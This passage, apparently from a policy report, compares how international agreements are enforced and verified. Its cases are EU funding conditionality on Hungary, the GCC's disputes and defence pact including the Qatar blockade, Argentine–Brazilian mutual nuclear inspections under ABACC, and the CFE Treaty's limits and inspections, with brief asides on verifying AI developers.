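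In return for the judicial reform, the Commission released about €10.2 billion to Hungary on 13 December 2023, according to Portfolio's *European Commission unblocks €10.2 billion of cohesion funds for Hungary* (2023). The day before, Hungary's parliament had created the Sovereignty Protection Office, with broad powers to investigate people and groups it suspected of serving foreign interests. On 14 December, EU leaders met to decide whether to open membership talks with Ukraine, which Orbán had threatened to block. He left the room while the others agreed to the talks. The Commission denied any connection between the release and the decision on Ukraine. The European Parliament sued over the release. In February 2026 Tamara Ćapeta, an adviser to the Court, concluded that the Commission had not properly considered new laws that might undo the reform or explained why it had departed from its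 own conditions, according to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union (2026). Her opinion does not bind the judges. The episode shows how a member with a veto over foreign policy can make it politically difficult for the others to keep punishing it.

#### What the money achieved

The EU moved quickly to release the remaining funds after the change of government. In May 2026 Magyar and the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, agreed terms for unlocking €16.4 billion. On 13 October the governments lifted the 2022 suspension, which freed €4.2 billion, according to Euronews' *EU ends anti-corruption funding curbs on Hungary, freeing €4.2bn* (2026). Hungary has permanently lost part of the original €6.3 billion because EU money expires if a country does not use it in time. The first €1 billion expired at the end of 2024. A revised recovery plan worth €10 billion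 was approved in July, according to Bonini (2026), and in mid-October the Commission was still assessing Hungary's request for payment. The last €2.2 billion of the May deal still depends on further reforms, according to Mediafax's *Consiliul UE a încheiat mecanismul de condiționalitate impus Ungariei*.

It is harder to say whether the freeze helped to remove Orbán, though it may have been one cause among several. Klára Dobrev, a Hungarian socialist in the European Parliament, says that he had built his system on EU money and fell soon after it stopped. Magyar campaigned on a promise to bring the funds back. But the election came more than three years after the freeze began, and in between Hungary also had high inflation, a stagnant economy and a scandal over a presidential pardon. During the freeze, Orbán still passed new laws of the kind that had led to it.

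The Commission may also be more forgiving of governments it likes. In early 2024 it cleared the way for Poland to receive up to €137 billion after a pro-EU coalition took office, before most of the promised court reforms had become law. The legal scholars John Morijn and Kim Lane Scheppele, whom Wahl cites, say that this was too fast and that Hungary should get its money only once the new laws are in use. Their advice is sensible, because a penalty that ends when a friendlier party wins gives officials less reason to finish the reforms.

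### The Gulf's unused dispute commission

The GCC's charter provides for a Commission for the Settlement of Disputes, which has no permanent judges. The six rulers, meeting as the Supreme Council, may appoint a commission for a particular dispute and choose its members. The commission then sends them a recommendation, and any substantive decision they make must be unanimous among those voting. The rulers have never used this procedure. When Bahrain and Qatar disputed the Hawar Islands and the waters around them, the case went to the International Court of Justice, which ruled in 2001, and both governments accepted the result.

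In November 2013 the Gulf rulers made a written agreement in Riyadh not to interfere in one another's affairs, support hostile media or back the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement that several of them saw as a threat to their rule. The agreement was aimed mainly at Qatar, which hosted members of the Brotherhood and owned the broadcaster Al Jazeera. A 2014 text on implementation allowed the other members to act against a state that did not comply, but no independent body would decide whether it had complied.

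On 5 March 2014 Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Bahrain withdrew their ambassadors from Qatar, saying that it had broken the agreement. The dispute ended that November with a supplementary agreement. Withdrawing the ambassadors was a fairly mild penalty, and it produced modest concessions. Around the time the dispute ended, Qatar asked several Brotherhood figures to leave, and Al Jazeera closed its Egyptian channel.

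### The blockade of Qatar, 2017–2021

On 5 June 2017 the same three states, joined by Egypt, cut off relations with Qatar altogether. They closed their airspace and ports to it, and Saudi Arabia shut Qatar's only land border, which had carried about 40 percent of its food imports. They gave most Qatari visitors and residents two weeks to leave. Kuwait and Oman, the other two GCC members, did not join the boycott, and Kuwait's emir tried to mediate.

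In late June the four states sent Qatar thirteen demands and gave it ten days to accept them. They included:

- closing Al Jazeera;
- reducing ties with Iran;
- shutting a Turkish military base;
- cutting links with the Brotherhood and with several armed groups;
- handing over wanted people;
- paying compensation;
- bringing its foreign, military and economic policy into line with its neighbours'.

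Qatar would also have had to accept monthly compliance checks for a year, quarterly checks for another year and annual checks for ten years after that. This verification would have been far-reaching, but the accusers would have controlled all of it and accepted no checks on themselves, and Qatar refused the terms.

The ratings agency Moody's estimated that Qatar used $38.5 billion of its reserves to support its economy in the first two months of the blockade. Qatar could afford this because it is one of the world's largest exporters of liquefied natural gas and kept selling by sea. It moved its imports to ports in Oman, bought food from Turkey and Iran, and flew in dairy cows. Turkey sent more troops. The United States, which has its largest Middle Eastern air base in Qatar, sent mixed signals at first and then pressed all sides to settle. By August 2017 Qatar had restored full diplomatic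 relations with Iran, the opposite of what the four states wanted.

Since the GCC had no court, Qatar brought cases against its neighbours at the International Court of Justice, the UN's civil aviation body and the World Trade Organization. None of these could rule on the real dispute, which was whether Qatar had kept the Riyadh agreements.

The blockade ended on 5 January 2021 at a summit in Al-Ula, Saudi Arabia. The four states reopened their borders and airspace, and Qatar agreed to drop its lawsuits. The blockading states got very little of what they had demanded. Al Jazeera stayed on the air and the Turkish base stayed open. American and Kuwaiti mediators had pushed for the deal, and the Saudi government wanted Gulf unity against Iran and a better start with the incoming Biden administration.

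It is unclear whether the action against Qatar counts as enforcement. The three Gulf states said they were punishing a breach of a written agreement, and Qatar probably had broken parts of it. But Egypt, which joined them, was not a GCC member, several of the demands went well beyond the agreement, and the states accusing Qatar also judged whether it had broken the agreement. A neutral finding might have brought Kuwait and Oman into the sanctions, or shown that Qatar had done less than its neighbours claimed. Either would have been more useful than the stalemate, which lasted three and a half years.

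### The defence agreement in the war with Iran

The six states signed a Joint Defence Agreement in December 2000 that treats an attack on one as an attack on all. They set up a joint command in 2013. The Stimson Center's *A turning point for Gulf security* describes their long-standing joint force, the Peninsula Shield, as largely symbolic.

The agreement's first real test came in September 2025, when Israel bombed a site in Doha, Qatar's capital, to kill leaders of the Palestinian group Hamas. The GCC declared the bombing an attack on all its members, which TRT World's *What GCC’s activation of NATO-style joint defence pact means for regional security* describes as an unprecedented activation of the agreement. The practical response was joint exercises and talks on a shared missile shield, according to Al Majalla's *The GCC moves from ‘safe neutrality’ to ‘indivisible security’*.

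On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran. The Gulf states had assured Iran that their territory would not be used to attack it, but Iran bombarded all six, hitting American bases first and then ports, airports, and oil and gas plants. Their foreign ministers met online on 1 March and invoked the agreement. They reserved the right to respond, individually or collectively (Al Mahmoud 2026, *Gulf states condemn 'heinous' Iranian attacks and stress legal right to respond*).

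The Gulf states mostly responded individually. MP-IDSA's *Deteriorating GCC–Iran Relations amid Renewed Tensions in West Asia* says that they refrained from military retaliation. *The 2026 U.S.-Iran War and the Transformation of the Gulf Security Architecture* (Jang and Lee, 2026) cites reports that the UAE secretly struck Iranian energy sites together with the United States and Israel, and that Saudi Arabia carried out limited strikes of its own. Both papers may be right about what they could observe, since an account of what governments did openly would omit covert attacks. Neither describes an operation under GCC command.

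The Gulf states' lack of preparation weakened their defence. Jang and Lee estimate that in about a month they fired some 2,400 interceptor missiles, more than 85 percent of their pre-war stock, often at cheap drones. They stopped most of what Iran launched, mainly with American-supplied systems, but had no complete network for sharing warnings across borders in real time. When their leaders met in Jeddah on 28 April, they repeated that an attack on one was an attack on all and called for faster work on an early-warning system for ballistic missiles, according to Khaleej Times' *GCC leaders say trust with Iran has eroded* (2026).

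Meanwhile the members looked for protection elsewhere. The UAE brought in Israeli air-defence batteries and their crews. Saudi Arabia, which did not want to be seen working openly with Israel, signed a pact with Turkey and Pakistan on 7 August that also treats an attack on one as an attack on all. The pact's public text leaves the response undefined (The Indian Express, *Saudi-Pakistan-Turkey pact*, 2026). The International Bar Association's *The Gulf's recalibration* judges that the Gulf's early solidarity "quickly buckled". That may be too harsh, since the six kept issuing joint statements and none sided with Iran. But they disagreed about whom to rely on, and the GCC agreement gave them no way to settle that.

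On 10 November the defence ministers approved a forward command in Kuwait and agreed to assign forces to it. *Kuwait hosts GCC talks on activating new military command* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reported that planners met there from 24 to 26 November, but that the Kuwaiti army gave no launch date or troop numbers. Analysts quoted in *Will the GCC's new military command in Kuwait strengthen Gulf defenses* (Malvisi, 2026) say the command's value will depend on committed troops, shared intelligence and the authority to act without long political consultations. The rulers could have granted that authority at any time since 2000 but have not. If they grant it after nine months of Iranian attacks, the threat will have done more to persuade them than the similarity of their governments.

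### Similar regimes, courts and money

The Gulf states are about as alike as any six neighbours in the world, but their similarity has not given them rules they can enforce on one another. It has helped when a ruler's throne was in danger. In March 2011 Saudi and Emirati forces entered Bahrain under the Peninsula Shield's banner at the king's request, while his government crushed mass protests. The Gulf's shared values favour protecting rulers but help little when two rulers quarrel.

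A defender of the shared-values explanation could reply that Qatar's rulers did not share their neighbours' values, because they were willing to back Islamist movements that the Saudis and Emiratis feared. This is a reasonable objection, since the definition of shared values used here includes how states behave abroad. But it makes the condition very demanding, because few groups of states would meet it if six hereditary monarchies with a common language, religion and source of wealth do not.

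The EU's experience fits both explanations less well. Its governments shared values when they designed the system, and Hungary accepted the Court's authority when it joined in 2004. It is hard to imagine them giving a court such powers without considerable trust. But once Hungary's government moved away from those values, the tool that relied on the other members' shared convictions failed completely. The fines and frozen funds partly worked, because they did not need every government's consent and because Hungary wanted the money. They led to a few lasting reforms and cost Hungary more than a billion euros, but the country did not change course more generally until voters replaced the government.

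This comparison cannot show that a court would have prevented the blockade of Qatar, because the EU and the GCC also differ in trade and common funds. EU members sell each other well over half of their exported goods, whereas Gulf states mostly sell oil and gas to Asia and trade little among themselves. Leaving the EU is therefore expensive, as Britain found, and Orbán never seriously tried it. The GCC also has no large common budget from which it could withhold payments, and Qatar would not have needed the money. A Gulf court with nothing to withhold might well have been suspended by its member governments, as SADC's was. The EU's courts, wealth and trade grew together over seventy years, so the comparison cannot show which of them contributes most to enforcement.

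Even in the EU, the threat of losing funds has much less effect on the countries that supply them. Some of these countries have still paid fines, as France did after the Court of Justice fined it in 2005 for tolerating the sale of undersized fish. The hardest case was Germany, the largest contributor, whose constitutional court declared in May 2020 that it would not follow a Court of Justice ruling on the European Central Bank. The Commission opened a case against Germany a year later and closed it in December 2021, after the German government promised in writing to respect the Court of Justice's authority.

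## Argentina and Brazil: mutual nuclear inspections

The European Commission could accept Germany's written promise in 2021 because court rulings are public and another breach would have been obvious. A promise not to build nuclear weapons is harder to rely on, because a government can break it in secret. In the late 1970s Argentina and Brazil were both trying to enrich uranium, partly in secret, and neither would open its whole nuclear programme to international inspectors. Enrichment raises the share of the isotope uranium-235, and the same technology can make fuel for a power station or material for a bomb. Yet since 1992 inspectors from each country have inspected the other's nuclear plants.

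### Rivals with a shared grievance

The two countries had competed for influence since colonial times, and each army kept plans for war with the other. In the 1970s they quarrelled over the Itaipu dam, which Brazil was building with Paraguay on the Paraná river, a few miles upstream from Argentina. But they agreed on nuclear diplomacy. Both refused to join the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which lets five states keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to every other member. They thought the treaty was designed to keep countries like theirs dependent on the great powers for technology. A 1978 American law cut off nuclear exports to countries that would not accept inspection of all their nuclear plants, and both governments responded by speeding up their own enrichment work.

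According to Americas Quarterly (2015), both governments considered this denial of technology a bigger threat than the other's nuclear programme. Much of the evidence comes from *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation* by Mallea, Spektor and Wheeler (2015), who brought former officials from both countries to Rio de Janeiro in March 2012 and questioned them using declassified cables. They warn that these officials tended to remember the process as smoother than the documents show. The success story also suits both countries' diplomats, because their governments have used it to fend off more intrusive international inspections.

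The idea of mutual inspection came from Paul Findley, a Republican congressman from Illinois, who travelled to Buenos Aires and Brasília in August 1977 to suggest that the two countries inspect each other outside the NPT. Brazil's foreign ministry rejected the plan at once, but the Argentines liked it and kept coming back to it.

Argentina and Brazil settled the dam dispute in 1979. In May 1980 General João Figueiredo became the first Brazilian president to visit Argentina since 1935, and he and General Jorge Videla signed an agreement to cooperate on nuclear technology. Officials had tried four times since 1967 to draft such an agreement. It covered exchanges of information, materials and products, but not inspections.

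### The presidents visit each other's plants

In November 1983 Argentina announced that it could enrich uranium at Pilcaniyeu, a plant in Patagonia that it had kept secret. It had told Brazil's president first, in a letter. The news surprised Brazilian officials, who pushed ahead with their own enrichment work. Brazil stayed calm partly because Argentina had told it in advance, and partly because a diplomat at its embassy in Buenos Aires studied the plant's power supply and concluded that it could not run enough compressors to enrich much uranium.

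The next month Raúl Alfonsín took office as Argentina's elected president. In 1984 a Brazilian diplomat informally proposed a joint declaration renouncing nuclear explosions. Argentina agreed, but the Brazilian foreign ministry found no support elsewhere in the government and had to withdraw the proposal. In 1985, when Brazil also had a civilian president, José Sarney, Argentina proposed mutual inspections. Brazil turned this down and accepted only a working group.

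Sarney and Alfonsín first met in November 1985, at Foz do Iguaçu on the border. The month before, Brazilian military aircraft had twice changed course to fly over Pilcaniyeu. Alfonsín responded to Brazil's wariness by asking to visit the Itaipu dam with Sarney there and then. The two presidents also declared that their nuclear programmes were peaceful.

In August 1986 the newspaper Folha de S.Paulo revealed that the Brazilian air force had drilled deep shafts at Cachimbo, apparently for nuclear tests. Brazil told Argentina that the shafts were for storing nuclear waste. Adolfo Saracho, who ran nuclear affairs at Argentina's foreign ministry, recalled that relations were good and that his side did not ask for more reassurance. *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation between Brazil and Argentina* (Spektor 2015) describes Argentina's approach as "strategic patience". Argentina could be patient because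 its officials knew that Brazil's secret research was small and split between rival armed services.

Alfonsín invited Sarney to Pilcaniyeu in July 1987. When Brazil mastered enrichment later that year, Sarney sent an envoy, Rubens Ricupero, to tell Alfonsín before the public heard. Ricupero compared the new situation to a tied game. Brazil's nuclear establishment had resisted any limits while Argentina was ahead, but it was easier to freeze the situation once the two countries were level. Alfonsín visited Brazil's enrichment plant at Iperó in April 1988, and in November Sarney visited an Argentine plant at Ezeiza built to extract plutonium from used fuel.

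The presidents could not verify much on guided tours, but their visits showed that both could open secret plants over the objections of their own officials. Scientists and technicians also began visiting the other country's plants.

### From declarations to treaties

Carlos Menem of Argentina and Fernando Collor of Brazil both won elections in 1989 by promising to bring down inflation. They saw their countries' nuclear programmes as expensive and a deterrent to foreign investors. In September 1990 Collor publicly sealed a shaft at Cachimbo, and in November he and Menem announced a common system for tracking nuclear material. They signed a bilateral treaty on 18 July 1991, and it took effect that December. In it, both countries renounced all nuclear explosives, including the "peaceful" ones they had once wanted the right to develop. The treaty also created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for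 Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) to check compliance.

Other countries still had reason for doubt, because two states that inspect only each other could cover for each other. So in December 1991 Argentina, Brazil and ABACC signed the Quadripartite Agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear plants worldwide. Since the agreement took effect in March 1994, the IAEA has inspected alongside ABACC and reached its own conclusions. Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998, after several years of inspecting each other.

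If one country seriously breaches the bilateral treaty, the other may suspend or end it and notify the UN and the Organization of American States. The IAEA's governing board can also report a violation to the UN Security Council. None of this has happened, so the case provides good evidence about verification but very little about punishment.

### How an inspection works

Argentina and Brazil each appoint two of the four members of ABACC's governing commission and six of the twelve members of its secretariat. The top two officials, one from each country, swap jobs every year.

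ABACC's inspectors work in their own countries' nuclear industries, and the agency calls them up for particular missions. Argentines inspect Brazilian plants, and vice versa. The inspectors therefore know how such plants work, and they come from the country with the most to lose if the other cheats.

Each plant's operator declares the plant's design and how much nuclear material it holds, and ABACC receives regular reports of every change. Inspectors visit to confirm that the plant matches its declared design. They then compare the plant's records with the government's reports, using software that ABACC developed and now shares with the IAEA.

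Next they check the records against the material itself by counting and weighing items, measuring radiation and sending samples to laboratories. Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of uranium, receives 40 and ships out 35. It should then hold 105. In general:

unaccounted-for material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant declares 105 kilograms of nuclear material and inspectors find 104.8, they have to decide whether measurement error can explain the difference. Seals show whether anyone has opened a container between visits, and cameras record movements. Inspectors also wipe surfaces for stray particles, which can reveal that a plant has enriched uranium further than it declared.

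ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) breaks down the work by country:

| 2024 | Argentina | Brazil |
|---|---|---|
| Facilities subject to inspection | 50 | 25 |
| Inspections | 52 | 60 |
| of which unannounced | 2 | 15 |
| Visits to check plant design | 39 | 22 |
| Inspector-days | 156 | 387 |

Brazil has half as many facilities as Argentina but took up far more of the inspectors' time, partly because they were at its Angra 2 power station almost continuously from April to September while the operator moved used fuel into dry storage. ABACC called on 55 of its 100 designated inspectors that year. They used 1,265 seals, made 1,581 measurements and audited accounts 95 times. The secretariat found no evidence that either country had broken the treaty.

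ABACC reports 119 inspections, 98 inspectors and 75 facilities for 2025. The material under its control came to 4,780 "significant quantities", each roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make a bomb. That total includes plutonium inside used fuel, which a state would first have to extract.

### The hidden centrifuges at Resende

In the early 2000s Brazil built a commercial enrichment plant at Resende, near Rio de Janeiro. It uses centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that separate uranium-235 from the heavier uranium-238. Brazil accepted inspections there but put the centrifuges behind panels, and in 2004 it refused to let IAEA inspectors see the machines. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's government argued that Brazil had a right to protect its technology from industrial espionage.

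Brazil had a reasonable argument for hiding its centrifuges, because an engineer can learn a lot about a centrifuge by looking at it, and the inspectors come from countries or companies that might want the design. Brazil may also have wanted to hide something embarrassing, since Mallea and colleagues write that its secret programme acquired centrifuge parts and blueprints in Europe. But inspectors who cannot see the machines have more trouble ruling out extra centrifuges or new piping for producing bomb-grade uranium.

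Late in 2004 they settled on partial access. Inspectors could examine pipes and valves around the centrifuges but not the machines. Inspectors weigh and sample the uranium gas entering and leaving the hidden area, look for connections that could let gas bypass the measuring points, and make unannounced visits. Any inspection of AI developers would face a similar problem with secret code and model weights.

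The compromise serves its main purpose of detecting whether Brazil is diverting uranium. It is less helpful for judging how fast Brazil could make bomb material if it expelled the inspectors, because that depends on the number and performance of its centrifuges.

Brazil has been firmer in refusing to sign the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives the IAEA more information and lets it visit places where a state has declared no nuclear material. Argentina has not signed it either. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members control nuclear exports, agreed to treat the four-party agreement as a provisional substitute for the protocol. Spektor reports that Argentine officials were divided over signing. Some thought it would build confidence abroad and encourage Brazil to follow, while others feared it would make ABACC redundant and end their only means of observing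 Brazil's programme.

### Brazil's nuclear submarine

Brazil has wanted a nuclear-powered submarine since 1979. It plans to arm the submarine only with conventional torpedoes, so the vessel itself would not break the NPT. Its fuel would be hard to monitor, because standard IAEA agreements let a state take nuclear material out of normal inspection for non-explosive military use, and inspectors cannot follow a reactor on a secret patrol. A government could in theory claim that uranium was in a submarine and use it for a bomb. Rauf (2025), in *Naval Nuclear Propulsion*, calls this a loophole in both the NPT and the IAEA's system. Australia's plan to acquire nuclear-powered submarines from the United States and Britain has raised the same problem since 2021.

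The four-party agreement requires special procedures for submarine fuel, but Brazil and the IAEA have yet to agree on them. In March 2026 Alexandre Rabello de Faria, the admiral in charge of the navy's nuclear programme, discussed the talks, which had no deadline, in a BBC interview carried in Correio Braziliense, *Brasil não pode abrir mão de submarino nuclear nem ceder à pressão* (2026). Some IAEA officials favour the Additional Protocol as a solution, but Rabello opposes it, saying that Brazil cannot make concessions that compromise its defence.

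There is still time, because the submarine is far from finished. The navy is assembling a prototype reactor on land at Iperó, which Rabello hopes to start within five years, and it plans to begin the hull in 2027. It has moved the launch from 2024 to 2033 and then to 2037, and Ekonomim's *Brezilya nükleer denizaltı projesini 2038 yılına erteledi* reported a further delay to 2038. Lula visited the site in August 2026 and promised funding, according to Folha de S.Paulo, three months after his government cut 4.4 billion reais from the defence budget. Petronotícias' *A NUCLEP DÁ UM PASSO A FRENTE PARA A CONSTRUÇÃO DO SUBMARINO* reported that the state company NUCLEP finished its work on a test section of the hull in September.

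### Did trust come first?

The University of Birmingham's *Workshop on The Origins of Argentina Brazil Nuclear Cooperation* (2012) summarises the conclusion of the project behind the Rio conference, which was that Argentina and Brazil's political rivalry never became a nuclear one. Older accounts, including Kupchan's, describe two states hedging against the possibility of each other's bomb until a weakened Argentina made concessions. The declassified documents mostly support the project's conclusion. They also show that Brazil's generals felt weak, with a failing economy and a restless public. Still, intelligence services in both countries warned at the time of a dangerous arms race, and the testimony comes largely from diplomats proud of having prevented one.

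The two governments did not trust each other much, but they had little fear of each other. Brazil's aircraft flew over Pilcaniyeu, and its government refused inspections for five years after Argentina proposed them. Still, neither side thought the other was close to a bomb, so neither would have lost much by discovering a secret programme a year late. In Jervis's terms, the gain from cheating and the harm from being cheated were both low, so agreeing to inspections carried little risk. Inspections might also ease pressure from Washington, which threatened sanctions but supported mutual inspections and helped pay to train the inspectors.

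Democracy cannot have started the process, because military governments settled the dam dispute and signed the 1980 agreement. It helped later, when Alfonsín and Sarney used the plant visits to assert control over their armed forces, and when Brazil's elected legislators wrote a ban on non-peaceful nuclear activity into the 1988 constitution. But both countries had civilian presidents from March 1985, and the inspection treaty came only in 1991. By then Brazil had matched Argentina's enrichment technology, the Cold War was over, and both presidents badly wanted foreign money. Personalities also mattered. Several participants in Rio doubted that Tancredo Neves, who won Brazil's presidency in 1985 but died before taking office, would have moved as far or as fast as Sarney, even though Brazil would have been equally democratic under him.

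Both governments regarded the NPT as discriminatory, but each could accept inspectors from a country that accepted its own in return. VeSPoTec's *New Perspectives on Nuclear Verification* describes this principle as "neighbour-watching neighbour". This reciprocity probably also helped the arrangement to last. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly's *Observer status for the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control* recorded a joint request from the two governments on ABACC's behalf, although their presidents, Lula and the libertarian Javier Milei, were on openly bad terms.

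Inspections have not removed all suspicion, though. ABACC carried out more inspections in 2025 than in 2024, although Adler and Barnett expected states to rely less on monitors as trust grew. This is partly because the inspections also reassure foreign suppliers and the IAEA, but Spektor concludes that the system manages mistrust and has not eliminated it. During Lula's first presidency, from 2003 to 2011, a science minister and a vice-president spoke favourably of Brazil acquiring nuclear weapons technology, and the government disowned their remarks. In a 2009 American diplomatic cable that Spektor quotes, Argentine officials considered what they would do if Brazil left ABACC or developed a nuclear weapons capability. They thought this was unlikely, but that Argentina would respond by demonstrating an advanced peaceful technology, such as a nuclear-powered icebreaker, rather than by building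 a bomb.

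## Europe's limits on conventional weapons, 1990 to 2023

NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact had far more to fear from each other during the Cold War than Argentina and Brazil, whose nuclear programmes posed little threat to each other. The two alliances kept tens of thousands of tanks in Europe, and NATO's planners worried that a surprise attack could overrun West Germany before reinforcements arrived from America. Yet in 1990 members of both alliances signed a treaty that capped their tanks, guns and aircraft and let each side's officers enter the other's bases to count them.

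### From Helsinki to the first inspections

In August 1975, after a long conference on European security, the United States, Canada, the Soviet Union and 32 European states signed the Helsinki Final Act. They promised not to use force against one another, to respect existing borders, to stay out of one another's internal affairs and to respect human rights. These promises were political and not legally binding.

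The signatories also agreed on modest confidence-building measures, a term diplomats now also use about AI. A state planning an exercise with more than 25,000 troops would tell the others at least 21 days in advance, so that nobody would mistake it for the start of an invasion. It could choose whether to invite foreign observers, and nobody had a right to inspect. In September 1981, while the Solidarity movement was challenging Poland's communist government, the Soviet Union held a huge exercise near the Polish border and left the number of troops out of its notice. The United States called this a violation, but the Soviet Union faced no consequences.

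In September 1986, at a follow-up conference in Stockholm, the same states tightened the rules. They lowered the threshold for notice to 13,000 troops or 300 tanks and lengthened the notice period to 42 days. Any state that suspected an unannounced exercise could demand an inspection on the ground, and the host had to accept up to three a year. Soviet governments had long dismissed such inspections as spying. In August 1987 American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk, the first inspection under the new rules.

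### What the 1990 treaty required

Twenty-two states signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) in Paris on 19 November 1990. They wanted to make a surprise attack impossible, so they limited the five kinds of weapon that an army needs to seize territory quickly. The official text in the UK Foreign Office's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1993) sets the same ceilings for each alliance, plus a lower ceiling for any single country:

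| Weapon | Each alliance | Any one country |
|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 20,000 | 13,300 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 20,000 |
| Artillery pieces | 20,000 | 13,700 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | 5,150 |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | 1,500 |

The limits covered the land from the Atlantic to the Ural Mountains. The negotiators left little room for argument about which weapons counted. They defined a battle tank, for example, as a tracked armoured vehicle that weighed at least 16.5 tonnes empty and carried a gun of at least 75 millimetres that could turn through a full circle. They also listed existing models by name.

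Within the total area, the treaty set nested zones with tighter limits towards the centre, to keep armies away from the line between the alliances. Separately, each alliance could keep only 4,700 tanks in active units on the "flanks" in the north and south-east, which included Norway, Turkey and the Soviet military districts around Leningrad and the Caucasus.

A country over its limits had 40 months to get rid of the surplus, including a quarter within 16 months and 60 percent within 28. It could cut the weapons up, convert some vehicles to civilian use, put weapons on display or use them as targets. Foreign inspectors could watch this work.

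The treaty had no court and no list of penalties. Complaints went to a Joint Consultative Group of all the parties, which decided by consensus, so the accused state could block a decision. A state could leave on 150 days' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests. It had to say what the events were, but it did not need the other parties' agreement.

### How the inspections worked

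Every year each party gave the others a list of its units, their locations and their weapons, and inspectors checked a sample. The Federation of American Scientists' online copy of the *Protocol on Inspection* gives the quotas. A state had to accept inspections equal to 20 percent of its declared units and depots in the first 120 days, 10 percent a year during the three years of reductions, 20 percent in the 120 days after that, and 15 percent a year from then on. A country with 200 units and depots would have received up to 40 inspections in the first four months and up to 30 a year in the long run.

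The inspecting state gave 36 hours' notice of a team's arrival but could wait until the team had arrived to name the site, which left the host little time to hide anything. A team had up to nine members, mostly military officers sent by the parties. They could bring cameras, binoculars and tape measures and stay at a site for up to 48 hours. The host could not refuse an inspection of a declared site, although its escorts could keep inspectors away from points it called sensitive.

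A state hiding extra tanks would be unlikely to keep them at its declared sites, so each state also had to accept some "challenge inspections", in which a team could ask to search any area of up to 65 square kilometres. The host could refuse, but it then had to offer some other reassurance that the area held no weapons limited by the treaty. The parties also promised not to conceal weapons from one another's satellites.

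### Weapons destroyed and inspections carried out

By May 1996 the parties had reported getting rid of more than 58,000 weapons, according to an official American history of the inspections on the FAS website. Later totals are higher because some countries kept cutting. Graef's *The end of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* gives a range from 50,000 to more than 70,000, depending on the years counted. The parties carried out more than 5,500 inspections over about 20 years, according to Simonet (2025).

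The American history also compares what some countries held in the treaty area when reductions began and when they were due to end:

| Country | July 1992 | November 1995 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 42,692 | 25,356 | −41% |
| Germany | 22,300 | 8,599 | −61% |
| Ukraine | 18,341 | 13,950 | −24% |
| United States | 12,846 | 4,718 | −63% |
| France | 8,219 | 7,080 | −14% |

The treaty did not cause all of these cuts. The United States was already sending troops from Germany to the Gulf War and shrinking its army. Germany had inherited East Germany's arsenal and did not want most of it, and Russia could no longer afford the Soviet army. The treaty probably contributed by making the cuts visible and hard to reverse. In less than four years, American inspectors took part in 564 inspections, about half of them as guests on teams led by other countries.

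Moscow also tried to get around the rules. Before signing, the Soviet Union had moved tens of thousands of weapons east of the Urals, outside the treaty area. It then claimed that army divisions it had transferred to the navy were exempt. NATO governments held back ratification until the Soviet government agreed, in June 1991, to count the naval units and destroy some of the weapons beyond the Urals. In 1996 Russia was still promising to finish that destruction by 2000. Withholding ratification was effective pressure because Moscow still wanted the treaty in 1991.

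### How opposed were the two sides?

The treaty's timing complicates its use as evidence that hostile political systems can accept binding, inspected limits. The two alliances agreed the mandate for the talks on 10 January 1989, when communist parties still ruled every member of the Warsaw Pact. The mandate already called for equal, lower levels of weapons and on-site inspection as a right. The talks opened in Vienna in March.

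By the time the leaders signed the treaty twenty months later, non-communists led the governments of Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia, and East Germany had ceased to exist. Two days after the signing, the leaders of all the Helsinki states, including the Soviet Union, adopted a charter that called democracy the only system of government for their nations. The Warsaw Pact, one of the two alliances the treaty was meant to balance, dissolved in July 1991, and the Soviet Union dissolved that December. The treaty formally entered into force in November 1992.

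The encyclopedia entry *CFE Treaty* says that most of the required cuts fell on Soviet forces, and argues that this would have been inconceivable if the Cold War had not been close to its end. Earlier history supports this, since the same two alliances held talks in Vienna from 1973 to early 1989 on cutting troops in central Europe and never agreed on how many soldiers the Warsaw Pact had there.

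However, Soviet policy changed before the Soviet system did. The Stockholm rules date from 1986, when Mikhail Gorbachev had led the country for eighteen months and the Communist Party had no legal rival. Gorbachev wanted to spend less on the army, and in December 1988 he announced at the UN that he would cut it by 500,000 men whether or not the West did the same. A one-party state accepted foreign inspectors because it expected to gain. But the deep cuts came later, when the governments making them no longer saw one another as enemies. The European record is good evidence that states with rival systems can agree to inspect each other, but much weaker evidence that they would destroy thousands of weapons while they were still rivals.

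Dunay, in *Either Bring the Adapted CFE Treaty into Force or Do Not*, calls the CFE Treaty a "document of peace" because it could be negotiated only in stable conditions and its rules could not cope with violent conflict. Fighting in the Caucasus soon tested those rules.

### The flanks and the treaty that never took effect

In 1992 eight successor states divided the Soviet Union's quota among themselves. The flank limits, which had applied to the edges of one country, now applied to parts of Russia and Ukraine. In December 1994 Russia went to war in Chechnya, part of its southern flank, and it kept more heavy weapons in the region than the limits allowed.

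The other parties responded in May 1996 by redrawing the map so that the flank zone covered less of Russia, without changing the numerical limits. Russia exceeded the new limits too. Boese reported in *CFE Compliance Report Issued; Treaty Adaptation Talks Continue* that the American government found Russia, Ukraine, Belarus, Armenia and Azerbaijan all in breach, for reasons ranging from excess weapons to blocked inspections. It did not consider the breaches "militarily significant", since Russia and Ukraine were still within their overall totals.

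NATO's enlargement caused a larger problem, because Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic still counted towards the eastern group's ceiling when they joined in 1999. That November the parties signed an adapted treaty in Istanbul. It replaced the alliance ceilings with one for each country, let other states join, and barred foreign forces from staying in a country without its government's consent. Russia also promised in Istanbul to remove its forces from Moldova and Georgia.

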